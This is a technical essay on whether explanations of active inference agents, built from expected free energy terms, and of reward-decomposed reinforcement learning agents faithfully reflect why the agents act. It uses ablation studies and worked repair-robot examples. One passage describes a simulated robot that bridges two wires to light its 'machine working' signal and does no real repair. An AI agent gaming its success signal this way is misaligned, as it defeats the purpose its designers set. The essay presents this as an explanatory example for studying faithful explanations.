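A term can validly appear twice. In *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, the information about how the agent's sensors work has a weight of two when ambiguity is computed with the parameters averaged out. The paper traces one unit to an ambiguity term that assumes known parameters and the other to novelty. The algorithm in *BRAIN* has no such derivation.

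### A causal claim without a causal test

*BRAIN* says that active inference's potential for built-in explainability "has yet to be concretely validated", and it does not provide that validation, though it lists Albarracin and colleagues' proposal among its references. Its introduction announces detailed ablations (experiments that remove parts of a system), and its methods section announces tests that vary the weight of goals against information, but the evaluation reports neither. No operators tried the explanations.

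The controller may still pass the computation test if its program calculates the displayed terms before choosing. To count as causal, the explanations must also pass the change test. The comparison with reinforcement learning agents cannot serve as that test, because those agents differ in many ways besides lacking an information term, including having no generative model and learning differently.

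Kandemir and Çelikok make a much tighter comparison in their mathematical analysis. Under a fixed reward, their active inference agent groups situations in the same way as its main rival and holds the same beliefs about what each action leads to. When both always take the best-scoring action, they differ only in the term that makes them explore, so any difference in their guarantees must come from that term.

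### Adding and removing terms in three grid worlds

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, make a similar comparison by experiment. They start from a planner that treats choosing actions as ordinary probabilistic inference and add entropy terms until it minimises expected free energy. They test five planners in three small worlds, for 1,000 episodes each.

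The simplest planner uses belief propagation, a standard method of inference, with no added terms. It tends to be overoptimistic because, in assuming that it will reach its goal, it also assumes good luck along the way. The second planner corrects for this and maximises expected reward. The third also favours actions that could lead to many different states, which makes it a risk-minimising planner. The fourth, the full planner, adds ambiguity and novelty, the two terms that concern observations. The fifth, from earlier work by the same group, has no novelty term and alternates between updating its plan and updating its information terms.

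In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid with two hidden holes. Its sensors cover every cell but become less reliable with distance. The agent can use a step to switch on a scan mode, which makes all later readings almost certain.

RockSample has three rocks at known positions, each equally likely to be good or bad. The agent receives a reward of 2 for taking a good rock, −3 for taking a bad one, and 1 for leaving the grid. It can also check whether a rock is good, and the check is always right at the rock and right 75% of the time from two cells away.

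In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among four pits and a monster. It can sense that a danger is near, but not in which direction. A scan makes these signals clearer for one step.

| Planner | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, good rocks retrieved | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation | 51.9% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Reward only | 54.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimising | 50.0% | 0% | 24.0% |
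| Alternating, no novelty | 95.6% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Full expected free energy | 95.9% | 98.7% | 40.7% |

In RockSample, every planner except the full one walked straight to the exit and earned 1. Taking an unchecked rock loses 0.5 on average, so leaving was the best plan for a planner with no reason to check. The full planner averaged 4.01, which is within the margin of error of the 4.0 an agent would average by taking every good rock, avoiding every bad one and then leaving.

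### Ambiguity and novelty come apart

The alternating planner almost matches the full one in Frozen Lake but does no better than the reward-only planner in the other two worlds. Nuijten and colleagues attribute this to the difference between ambiguity and novelty. Switching on the scan mode in Frozen Lake moves the agent into states where its sensors stay reliable, which lowers ambiguity at every later step, so even a planner built only to avoid noisy observations will scan.

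A check in RockSample helps the agent only by revealing the rock's quality, since later observations are exactly as noisy as before. The model represents that quality as a fixed parameter, so the information is novelty. From two cells away, a reading has an entropy of 0.693 nats, or 0.562 once the rock's quality is known, so the check provides 0.131 nats of information. At the rock itself, it provides the full 0.693 nats.

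The same 0.131 nats would count as epistemic value instead of novelty if the model treated a rock's quality as a hidden state instead of a parameter. An engineer comparing two agents' logs could therefore conclude that novelty drove one and epistemic value drove the other, even though both had checked a rock for the same reason.

### How far the removals go

Adding the observation terms changed what the agents did. In RockSample, a planner with the terms retrieved almost every good rock, while the same kind of planner without them retrieved none. This is much stronger evidence than a chart of the terms, because it shows that they affect behaviour.

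The novelty term's effect in RockSample also depends on how these agents plan. They update their beliefs about the layout as real observations arrive, but hold those beliefs fixed while looking ahead. The reward-only planner therefore cannot foresee that a check would help it decide which rocks to take. A closed-loop reward maximiser could foresee this, and would check rocks without any novelty term. A perfect check makes a rock worth 1 on average, since the agent takes it half the time for a reward of 2 and otherwise leaves it. The novelty term therefore makes up for planning that ignores future learning, much as the epistemic value does for the open-loop repair robot.

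The results do not isolate the effect of novelty either. The full planner adds both ambiguity and novelty to the risk-minimising one, and the alternating planner, which lacks novelty, also uses a different algorithm. Some of the risk-minimising planner's failures in Wumpus World, where it scored 24.0%, may have come from poor optimisation rather than a missing term. In separate tests there, its calculations converged in at most 40% of runs.

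Watching the agents could not have shown which term was responsible. In one Wumpus World episode, the risk-minimising planner scanned once and the alternating planner scanned twice, although neither has a novelty term. Both ran out of time, while the full planner scanned between moves and reached the gold in 12 steps.

The effect of an information term can also depend on the task. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that, under a fixed reward, even a corrected information term gives no better guarantee than counting how often the agent has tried each action. But if an opponent sets new goals after seeing the agent's data, the corrected term gives better protection than a method that tailors its exploration to one goal.

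### When two terms can do the same work

*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* extends the planner of Nuijten and colleagues to agents that have to learn their models from scratch, and removes terms more selectively. In one maze, the agent does not know how its sensors behave. The short route passes through fog, where observations are unreliable, and a longer route avoids it. The full planner reached the goal in about 96 of 100 episodes, while the planner without the novelty terms never reached it.

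The failed agent still had its ambiguity term. Because it had no information about its sensors, it assigned maximum ambiguity to every cell it had not visited, and nothing rewarded it for learning more. It bumped into the wall beside the start in all 500 episodes.

In a second maze, the agent has to learn where a set of doors leads. It can gamble on a route that works half the time, or take a safe detour through the doors. The full planner took the detour in all 300 episodes. The ablations gave the following results:

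| Terms removed | Goals reached, of 300 | Goals reached by the detour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 |
| Entropy of predicted states | 298 | 298 |
| Novelty | 300 | 300 |
| Both | 146 | 0 |

The novelty and entropy terms both favour an untried door, because it offers much to learn and its destination is uncertain. Either term is enough to send the agent through, and removing both makes it gamble. An engineer who removed only one could wrongly conclude that it played no part. If removing a term changes nothing, that is therefore only weak evidence that the term played no part, unless the engineer has also tried removing it together with others.

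The same can happen in a single decision. Suppose that reading the perfect gauge also earned the repair robot 0.500 nats of novelty. Reading would then lead waiting by 0.788 nats. It would still lead by 0.095 nats without the epistemic value and by 0.288 without the novelty, but would trail by 0.405 if both were removed. It would be correct to say that the robot read the gauge to learn, but wrong to say that it read to learn where the fault was and would otherwise have waited.

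### Testing a single choice

Success rates over 1,000 episodes can show that a term matters in a task, but not that it decided a particular choice. In the table, the repair robot has three preferences for a gauge reading, with the preferred probability of a blank kept at 0.15. The perfect gauge provides 0.693 nats of information in each case.

| Preferred probability of each reading | Lead of reading | Lead without information | Did information decide? |
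|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | −0.223 | −0.916 | No, the robot waits either way |
| 0.10 | +0.288 | −0.405 | Yes |
| 0.20 | +0.981 | +0.288 | No, the robot reads either way |

If the robot met the three situations equally often, removing the epistemic value would change its behaviour a third of the time. An engineer could correctly report that information affects this robot's choices, but would be wrong to call it the deciding reason for every reading. A chart of the chosen action's terms would show the same 0.693 nats in the second and third rows.

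To test a term's effect on one choice, the engineer has to recompute the ranking without that term. The agent's beliefs, model, preferences, candidate plans, habits and precision must stay as they were when it made the choice. The engineer sets the term to zero for every option at every step of the plan, then applies the original selection rule. If the chosen action changes, the choice depended on the term. If the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, the engineer should compare the action's probability with and without the term.

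This test differs from an ordinary ablation because it keeps the beliefs fixed. An agent that runs without a term from the beginning visits different places and learns different things. The agent stuck at the wall soon had very different beliefs from the one that crossed the maze, so comparing their later choices would mix the direct effect of novelty with the effects of what they had learned since.

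The log described in *BRAIN* is not quite enough for the test. It records the total score of every action, so an operator could work out how close the decision was, but not how much of each score came from information. If the log saved the two terms separately, the operator could subtract one and recompute the ranking, at least for one-step plans.

The planners of Nuijten and colleagues adjust their predictions and actions together over many rounds of calculation, rather than scoring plans one by one. Removing one term can therefore change all the others, so an engineer would have to run the planner again from the stored beliefs to see the effect. The planners always take the most probable action, so random sampling would not affect the comparison between the two runs.

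The test can also show that different terms determined different parts of the same action. In the three-ball puzzle of Friston and colleagues, the agent simultaneously chooses a colour and a place to look. In one simulated trial, it already knew the rule and learned that the answer was red by looking at the centre ball and then the left one. It kept choosing red while it looked at the right ball, which was irrelevant to the answer. Feedback depends on the chosen colour and not on where the agent looks, so the agent's preferences explain why it chose red, but only the information terms could favour looking right. Without those terms, it should still have chosen red but would have had no reason to look anywhere in particular.

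### Interpreting a simulated market

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical or social system, updated with incoming data. *Active Digital Twins via Active Inference* (2025) describes a single-agent version, in which epistemic actions gather information or make the system's state easier to observe. *Multi-Agent Digital Twins for Strategic Decision-Making using Active Inference* (Mancinelli, Torzoni and colleagues, 2026) extends this to competing firms. Each firm decides how much to produce and infers its unsold stock from a noisy signal. It can pay for an analysis that removes the noise.

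One paper presents splitting expected free energy (G) as a way to gain "deeper interpretability into how policies are ranked". Its three terms are epistemic value, pragmatic value, and the error the agent expects to make because its inference is approximate. This error raises G. If it differs between policies, a display of only the first two terms will not add up to the score and could leave out the reason for the ranking.

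The pragmatic value also needs explaining, because it depends on a market price predicted by a separate machine learning model. The firm multiplies this price by possible sales to set its preferences, so the pragmatic value of the same sale changes whenever the prediction does. The decomposition can show that a policy became more attractive, but not why the predicted price rose.

Mancinelli and colleagues never report the values of these terms in their simulations. They plot production, stock, prices and the steps at which a firm paid for an analysis. In a market with three firms, the largest regularly buys analyses after demand has fallen twice. They attribute this to the firm perceiving the market as too weak. This explanation is plausible, but the firms draw their actions at random from their policy probabilities, so some purchases may be due more to chance than to the value of the information.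 When one firm's production becomes erratic, they describe the firm as "confused" by a competitor, again without giving the scores behind its choices.

A removal test would be fairly easy with their code, which has an option to weight the information gain about hidden states. Setting that weight to zero would remove the term, but they do not report doing so.

### Whether the explanations help people

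No published study appears to have tested explanations based on expected free energy with their intended users. The closest work concerns other kinds of agent. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studies agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, which resemble the beliefs and preferences of active inference. Participants considered three scenarios for each of two systems and reported how much they trusted the system. Some received explanations and rated their quality, while a control group received none.

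Ratings like these measure whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) includes a more demanding task, designed to test whether explanations help people identify what caused an agent to fail. Seventy people were randomly assigned to receive explanations or not.

Researchers studying expected free energy could ask people to predict an agent's choices, then run the agent to check. Participants might learn why the repair robot read the perfect gauge, then predict whether it would still read a gauge that is right 80% of the time. With its original preferences and one-step scoring, the robot would wait instead. Participants who had heard only that the robot was curious might well expect it to read the gauge, but those who had seen the terms for both options side by side could work out how much less informative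 the gauge could be before waiting became the better choice.

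## Explanations that rest on a wrong or learned model of the world

The robot with the stuck gauge expected information that the gauge could not provide. Any term of G can be wrong in this way, because the agent computes G entirely from its own model of the world.

*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes how a program can estimate the information gain of an action. The program generates an observation that is plausible under the model, updates a copy of the agent's belief as if it had been observed, and measures how much the belief changes. It repeats this with other generated observations and averages the results. The pragmatic value is also an average over predicted outcomes, so no term of G contains an actual future observation.

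### The faulty gauge

In the table, the robot always models its gauge as perfect, and only the real gauge changes. The last column gives the score that a robot with a correct model would compute. Waiting scores 1.897 nats in every row.

| Real gauge | Gain the robot expects | Gain the gauge offers | Robot's score for reading | Correct score for reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.609 | 1.609 |
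| Right 90% of the time | 0.693 | 0.368 | 1.609 | 1.935 |
| Stuck on "A" | 0.693 | 0 | 1.609 | 2.303 |

The robot reads the gauge for the same reason in all three cases, so a faithful explanation is identical in each. A robot with a correct model would read only the perfect gauge, though with the 90% gauge, waiting would score just 0.037 nats better than reading. To tell the cases apart, an engineer has to compare the accuracy written into the model with the gauge's actual record.

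A wrong model does not always lead to a wrong action. If the robot plans both steps and allows for later observations, it would also choose to read the 90% gauge under a correct model, with an advantage of 0.276 nats. The mistaken robot makes the same choice but overestimates the advantage at 0.447 nats. Wilson and colleagues' advice to trace odd actions to beliefs, preferences or assumptions would not help here, because the action is not odd. An auditor would have to check the model anyway, then rerun the decision with the error corrected to see whether it mattered.

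### Comparing expected and realised information

Wei describes epistemic value as the expected distance between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. Once the observation has arrived, a program can measure the actual distance and compare it with the expected one.

This comparison catches some errors. Suppose the gauge is otherwise perfect, but the model gives each reading a one-in-five chance of being too unclear to use. The robot then expects an average change in belief of 0.555 nats per reading. If half the readings are actually unclear, the logged change will average only 0.347 nats.

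The stuck gauge passes the same check. When the robot sees "A", it becomes certain that the fault is in part A, and its belief moves by 0.693 nats, exactly as forecast. This measures how far the belief moved, whether or not it moved towards the truth.

An engineer who later learns where each fault was can instead measure how far a reading moved the robot's beliefs towards the truth. This is the log probability the robot gave to the real fault after the reading, minus the log probability it gave before. In the next table, the robot models its gauge as right 99% of the time, because if it modelled the gauge as always right, a single wrong reading would make this measure minus infinity. All figures are averages in nats.

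| Real gauge | Expected gain | Change in belief | Gain measured against the real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.224 |
| Stuck on "A" | 0.637 | 0.637 | −1.614 |

Reading the stuck gauge leaves the robot worse informed than when it considered both faults equally likely. The robot gains less than the available 0.368 nats from the 90% gauge because it trusts each reading too much.

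Another possible warning is variational free energy, which measures how badly a model fits the observations so far. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) argues that if a generative model is wrong in some meaningful way, the agent cannot reduce its free energy to a satisfactory level. Whether this happens for the robot depends on its observations. If it reads the stuck gauge on ten machines and sees "A" every time, its model gives that sequence a probability of 1 in 1,024. It gives every other sequence of ten readings the same probability, so the free energy is 6.931 nats, which is what the robot would expect if its model were right.

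The results of the repairs reveal the fault. A robot that models its gauge as 99% accurate expects an average surprise of 0.056 nats when it sees the result of a repair. With the stuck gauge, half the repairs fail and the average surprise is 2.308 nats. The ten readings would also have revealed the fault if the robot had an alternative model in which the gauge was stuck, since ten readings of "A" have a probability of 1 under that model.

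Some agents look for evidence that separates rival models. When Friston and colleagues removed this goal from the agent in their three-ball puzzle, it could no longer decide between two plausible rules within 32 trials. When they kept only the information gain about hidden states, the two rules were equally plausible at the end, and the agent had come close to choosing a wrong rule after 15 trials. Even with all its information terms, such an agent can find a mistake in its model only if it has a better model for comparison.

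### Missing states, noise and the wrong preferences

A model can also leave out part of the world. Suppose the machines have a third part, C, which is at fault as often as A or B, and the gauge shows "A" or "B" at random when C is faulty. The robot's model includes only A and B, so the robot still expects 0.693 nats of information from the gauge, which actually provides 0.462. The display has no entry for part C because the model doesn't include it.

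A third of the repairs would then fail, and the robot could only conclude, wrongly, that the gauge had misread A as B or B as A. An engineer who looked at the robot's updated beliefs might well replace a working gauge.

*Active inference and deep generative modeling for cognitive ultrasound* (2024) points out that choosing the action with the least predictable observations maximises information gain, provided that the noise does not depend on the action. If the noise does depend on the action, this shortcut counts noise as information and so favours noisy sensors. A dial with four equally likely random readings has an entropy of 1.386 nats, so a program that ignored differences in noise would rank it above the perfect gauge, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats.

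In this case a reader could detect the error from the display. The robot's uncertainty about the fault is only 0.693 nats, and no observation can provide more information about a state than the agent lacks. An information gain of 1.386 nats must therefore be miscalculated or concern something other than the fault.

Preferences can also be wrong because they fail to express what the designer wanted. Suppose a green light is the robot's only evidence that the machine works, and the robot knows it could also turn the light on by bridging two wires. If it has not read the gauge, repairing a part at random scores 0.757 nats. Bridging the wires is certain to produce the preferred observation and has a lower score, 0.598, so the robot bridges them. The display would correctly show a high pragmatic value for "machine working". All the robot's predictions could be accurate, so neither failed forecasts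 nor a high free energy would warn the engineer. To find the error, someone has to compare the preferences with the purpose of the repair.

### Models learned for acting

The designer wrote the robot's model by hand. An agent that learns its model from its own actions can acquire a false belief, and those same actions can then keep it from finding evidence against that belief.

In *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) simulated a simplified bacterium looking for food. The agent senses whether it is facing up or down a chemical gradient, and prefers up. It can run forwards or tumble, which turns it in a random direction, but it has to learn what each action does. While learning, some agents chose actions by expected free energy (G), some by only its goal term, some by only its information term, and some at random.

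After 4,000 learning steps, 36% of the agents that had pursued only their goals could not move towards the food, while every other agent made some progress. Tschantz and colleagues examined one of the failed models. According to that model, tumbling was more likely than running to keep the agent facing up the gradient, even when it was already facing up. The agent tumbled continually, so it never collected the evidence that would have shown the model was wrong. "It tumbled because it expected a better gradient" would have been a faithful explanation of every step.

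They then gave a similarly mistaken model to an agent that used both terms, and plotted the goal and information terms for both actions. The agent tumbled for about 900 steps. As it learned more about tumbling, the information it expected from another tumble fell, until running had the better total. When it ran, it found that running kept it on course, and the goal term for running rose sharply.

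This chart includes the rejected actions, which the controller charts in *BRAIN* leave out. It shows that the agent first ran because it had learned nearly all it could by tumbling, while it still believed that running was worse for its goal. The information term for running stayed high until then, so an engineer would have been able to see that the agent had not tested this belief. The term measures novelty, which an agent expects only where it is uncertain about its model. A repair robot that is certain its gauge is perfect expects no novelty from the gauge, so an engineer could not see from the robot's display that this belief was untested.

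The agents that minimised G learned to find food in the fewest steps, but their models were less accurate than those of agents that acted at random. The G-minimising agents had learned a great deal about running up the gradient and much less about everything else. Tschantz and colleagues call such models "action-oriented" and regard this selectivity as an advantage, since the agent does not spend effort on facts it has no use for.

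The agents that pursued only their goals had the least accurate models overall, but they were the best at predicting the results of actions they chose themselves. This is a drawback for explanations, because a contrastive explanation also needs a prediction for the rejected action, and that is the part of the model that was learned from the least data. The explanation "It ran because tumbling would have turned it the wrong way" may rest on a reliable prediction about running but a prediction about tumbling that is little better than a guess.

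### When neural networks estimate the terms

In a large agent, a neural network often learns both the hidden states and how they change. A state may then be a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. A reader who is told that the agent gained 0.4 nats of information about such a state still doesn't know what the agent learned.

The amount of information is also only an estimate. In *Scaling active inference*, Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019) built an agent that treats the weights of its network as uncertain. To score a plan, the agent draws several sets of weights, simulates the plan several times with each, and computes the information terms from the spread of the predictions. Information about the weights is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the separate ones. It is large when the sampled networks disagree and close to zero when they all make the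 same prediction, whether that prediction is correct or not.

The agent's actions are continuous, so it cannot score every plan. It draws 1,000 plans of 12 steps, keeps the best 100, draws new plans similar to those, and repeats the process ten times.

Networks may also learn to predict the terms directly. In *Mind Dreamer*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train one function to stand in for pragmatic value and another for epistemic value. The program uses both to choose imagined situations for the agent to practise. A separately trained policy, in the reinforcement learning sense, then decides what the agent does in the real environment. The two values could explain why the agent practised a situation, but they fail the computation test as explanations of its actions.

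The program also discounts the value of rewards and the value of information at different rates. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, a reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its value, while information ten steps away keeps 12%. To stop the program from generating impossible situations, Xu and colleagues penalise situations whose consequences the learned model cannot predict with confidence. They also penalise situations that change when the model turns them into an image and back. Both checks rely on the learned model, so a situation could pass them and still be impossible.

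### An "epistemic value" that discouraged exploration

A program can compute a term that does the opposite of what its name suggests. Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) found this in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, where they built agents out of neural networks one part at a time. The agent receives an image of a square, an ellipse or a heart, and can move the shape up, down, left or right. It should take squares to the bottom left corner and the other shapes to the bottom right. When the shape crosses the bottom line, the reward depends on how close it is to the correct corner, and is zero in the middle. If the shape has not crossed after 50 moves, the agent gets a reward of −1.

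One network turned images into beliefs, another predicted the next belief, and a third, the critic, learned to predict G for each action. Champion and colleagues tried five definitions of G, one containing only the reward. They combined each with three ways of choosing an action: always taking the best one, sampling by softmax, and taking the best one but occasionally moving at random. Each agent trained for 500,000 iterations.

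Only the agents that maximised reward alone and did not use softmax solved the task. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent did better than any of them. The agent with the main definition of G moved the shape down almost every time. Its network was confident about the effect of moving down and uncertain about the effects of the other three actions.

The formula for G explains the agent's behaviour, since the agent minimises G. Standard G subtracts the epistemic value, so the agent seeks observations that will change its beliefs. The main definition that Champion and colleagues tested instead adds a divergence of the predicted belief from the belief after the observation, so the agent seeks observations that leave its beliefs unchanged. It could do this by repeating one action until it predicted the result well. Moving down was the best action to repeat because it earned zero on average,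 while the others led to the −1 penalty.

In the repair robot example, reading a gauge that is right 99% of the time provides 0.637 nats of information. This lowers the standard score to 1.665, so the robot reads the gauge. The divergence that Champion and colleagues used would instead add 1.614 nats to the expected surprise, giving reading a score of 3.917, and the robot would wait.

A log of this agent would list "epistemic value" as partly responsible for the repeated downward moves, and most readers would take that to mean curiosity. The term fails the label test but passes the computation test, and there is good evidence that it affected behaviour. When Champion and colleagues trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 iterations and then added 1% of the term, the reward fell sharply.

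These results are evidence against this particular term more than against information gain in general. One of the other definitions did reward a drop in uncertainty, but no agent using it solved the task, and in at least one case its calculations broke down during training. Champion and colleagues conclude that the right way to formulate epistemic value in such agents is still an open question.

They also tested a more standard formula with small tables of probabilities. It worked as intended when they made the sensor less informative. But when they moved the prior used to update beliefs away from the belief used to make predictions, the epistemic value fell even though the observation would change the agent's beliefs more. The robot would have the same problem if it predicted with equal probabilities for the two faults but updated from 0.9 and 0.1. The formula would then give a random gauge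 an epistemic value of −0.511 nats. Information gain cannot be negative when an agent predicts and updates from the same belief, so a negative value on the display is another sign of an error in the calculation.

### Learned states that people can read

Some researchers have tried to make the states of a learned model readable. The agent in *AXIOM* (2025) learns simple video games from pixels. It divides each image into objects and describes each one by properties such as position, colour and shape. It groups the objects into types and represents their movements as simple patterns, such as a ball in free flight. When its existing patterns don't fit what it sees, it adds a new one, and it later merges redundant ones.

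A person can look at the agent's imagined future and see where it expects each object to go. In one game, a map of the agent's expected rewards and penalties shows a penalty at the bottom of the screen, where the player would miss the ball. An engineer could check this belief against the rules of the game, which would be much harder with a list of unnamed numbers.

The best evidence that these states are useful comes from runs in which the researchers changed the colours of all the objects halfway through. The agent treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they moved, so its performance dipped. Because the researchers could see how the model identified objects, they could correct its wrong assumption before a colour change by making it use shape alone, which restored its performance.

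However, the states are readable largely because the designers decided in advance which numbers would stand for position, colour and shape. The games also contain only plain shapes in single colours. *AXIOM* gives its built-in assumptions as its main limitation and proposes that future agents discover them from data.

The scores can be hard to interpret even when the states are readable. The printed formula for choosing a plan treats information gain as a cost, but according to the text, it encourages the agent to visit informative states. Someone would have to check the code to know which is right. The results without the information gain term don't settle this, because average reward was higher in eight of the ten games, often by less than the variation between runs, and lower in two. According to the text, the term slowed some games down by drawing the agent to informative places that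 carried penalties.

An information term may also cover only some of the model's named states. *Object-Centric Scene Representations using Active Inference* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that moves a camera to find a given view of an object. Its model includes the object's identity, position and orientation, but the information term in its score counts only what the agent would learn about position. If moving the camera helped the agent tell a cup from a bowl, the displayed information term would not include that gain.

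### Explaining the difference between two models

An engineer who understands the robot's scoring rule but thinks its gauge is right only 80% of the time would expect it to wait. The full list of terms will not explain to the engineer why the robot doesn't wait unless the engineer notices that the robot assumes the gauge is always right.

Researchers in explainable planning, which deals with programs that search for a sequence of actions to reach a goal, have developed a method for this situation. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue that a system that justifies its plan only by its own model is giving a soliloquy. They propose that it instead suggest changes to the listener's model until the plan is the best one in that model too. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) formally defines the explanation as this update to the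 listener's model.

The engineer would only need to be told that "the robot treats the gauge as at least 92% accurate", because reading the gauge then scores better than waiting. The method usually searches for the smallest sufficient update, so that people don't have to hear about every difference. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several updates may tie for smallest, and that people value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

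A false update can also make the plan look right. If the engineer came to believe that the robot's preferred probability for a blank was 0.12 instead of 0.15, reading the 80% gauge would score slightly better than waiting, but the explanation would rest on a preference the robot does not have. A faithful explanation has to take its corrections from the model the robot actually used.

An explanation can also mislead when the robot's model is wrong. Suppose the gauge is stuck and the engineer knows it. If the explanation is worded as "the gauge is accurate", the engineer can accept it only by replacing a true belief with a false one. "The robot treats the gauge as accurate" gives the same reason for the action and shows the engineer what to fix. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes the listener's model as an estimate of the robot's model, which fits the second wording because the engineer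 can correct that estimate and still keep a different opinion of the gauge.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a later study with the same main title, describes older explanations of plans as closer to a debugging tool for experts than to the explanations people give each other in daily life. It also acknowledges that a listener's model is hard to use even when the system has one. An engineer auditing a robot may need the debugging tool more, because the engineer is trying to find mistakes in the robot's model rather than to accept its plan.

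*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) offers a way to do this without a model of the listener. The user asks why the plan does not do something else, and the program adds that alternative as a constraint and produces a new plan to compare with the old one. The engineer could test the robot's assumptions in the same way, by lowering the gauge's accuracy in the model and rerunning the decision. From an explanation such as "The robot read the gauge because it treats the gauge as perfect, and would have waited if it had rated the gauge's accuracy below 92%," the engineer would learn which fact to check and how accurately to measure it.

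## Reward decomposition in reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning agents rank their actions by one number, the total future reward they expect. Like an undivided G, this number shows which action the agent ranks highest and by how much, but not why. Reward decomposition divides it into parts that a designer has named for the task, such as reaching a goal or hitting an obstacle. The method closely resembles the split of G, and researchers have tested it on several hundred people.

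### How the method works

The designer starts by writing the reward as a sum. For a delivery robot, the parts might concern the goal, the battery, bumps and time:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action and c runs over the parts. During training, the agent receives each part separately. For each part it learns a Q-value, Q_c(s, a), which is the total reward of that type it can expect if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. "Policy" here has its reinforcement learning meaning. Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The agent then adds up the parts and takes the action with the highest sum:

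Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

This sum equals the expected total reward only if every part assumes the same future behaviour, a condition that some training methods break.

Researchers first divided rewards to make learning faster. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gave every pellet, fruit and ghost in the video game Ms. Pac-Man its own reward. Each part depended on only a few facts about the game, such as the positions of the player and one ghost, so it was much easier to learn than the total. The agent scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program.

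*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) uses the parts of a decomposed reward to explain an agent's actions. In its example, an agent collects fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random. The programmer labels each reward with the location of a fruit or with "lightning", which gives nine reward types. If the agent moves right, an engineer can look up which fruits it expected to reach and how much lightning it expected to avoid.

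### Difference explanations and minimal explanations

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, developed two kinds of explanation from that earlier work. A reward difference explanation compares two actions by subtracting their Q-values part by part. Suppose the delivery robot takes route 1 instead of route 2, with these differences:

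| Part | Advantage of route 1 |
|---|---|
| Goal | +5 |
| Battery | +2 |
| Bumps | −3 |
| Time | −1 |
| Total | +3 |

Such a list becomes hard to read with nine or more parts, but a minimal sufficient explanation shortens it. The program adds up everything that counts against the chosen action, which is 3 + 1 = 4 for route 1, then finds the smallest set of advantages that together exceed this total. The goal is worth 5, so it is enough by itself.

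The second half of the explanation gives the disadvantages that made those advantages necessary. The program removes the smallest advantage from the set, then finds the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs the remaining advantages. Here the goal is the only advantage in the set, so removing it leaves nothing to outweigh. Any one disadvantage is then enough, and the program picks the largest. The full explanation is "route 1 for the goal, despite the bumps".

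If the goal were worth only 3 more on route 1, the explanation would need all four parts. The goal alone would no longer exceed 4, so the explanation would need the battery. Without the battery, the remaining advantage of 3 would equal the bumps, so the explanation would also need the time.

Explanations are often shorter than that. In one of Erwig and colleagues' comparisons, a single fruit worth 0.14 outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. In another, it took three fruits, together worth 0.22, to outweigh disadvantages of 0.20. One part was enough in the vast majority of the comparisons they computed for the fruit collector.

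### Learned values that describe another agent

Van Seijen and colleagues trained a value function for each part of the reward as if the agent would go on to do whatever was best for that part alone. This speeds up learning, but the value functions then rest on incompatible assumptions about the agent's future actions.

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor between a storeroom, where it can earn a reward of 10 for collecting supplies, and a charging room, where it can earn 8. Entering either room ends the task. The robot can also stay in the corridor for a step, which reduces the value of any later reward by 10%.

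| Action | Supplies | Charging | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the storeroom | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Enter the charging room | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Stay, with each part learned separately | 9 | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Stay, with both parts following the same policy | 9 | 0 | 9 |

When the two values are learned separately, the supplies value is calculated as if the robot will enter the storeroom next, and the charging value as if it will enter the charging room. Their sum counts both rewards even though the robot can enter only one room at a time, so the robot stays in the corridor at every step and never earns anything.

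Juozapaitis and colleagues found this behaviour in a small grid world. An agent trained in this way stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, and the agent's value for gold still included gold it could collect if the episode continued. Its explanation for walking into the wall was therefore a larger expected reward for gold, even though it never went to get the gold.

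They fixed the problem by finding the action with the highest total, then updating every part on the assumption that the agent will take that action. They proved that the parts converge to their correct values when the agent stores them in a table and tries every action often enough. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in the grid world their network's values came very close to the correct ones.

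A different mismatch arises in SARSA, a standard learning method that estimates the value of the agent's behaviour during training, including the random actions it takes to explore. When the agent stops exploring, its Q-values still reflect the reward lost through those random actions.

The Ms. Pac-Man agent's values for reaching each location were calculated as if the player would move at random after the next step. The agent could use them to rank moves well enough to beat human players, but an engineer who read them as forecasts of the agent's behavior would be badly wrong.

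In all these cases, the program computes the parts and uses them to choose. The corridor robot stays because of its charging value of 7.2, and would enter the storeroom without it. It would be accurate to report that the robot acted on this value, but false to report that it was going to charge.

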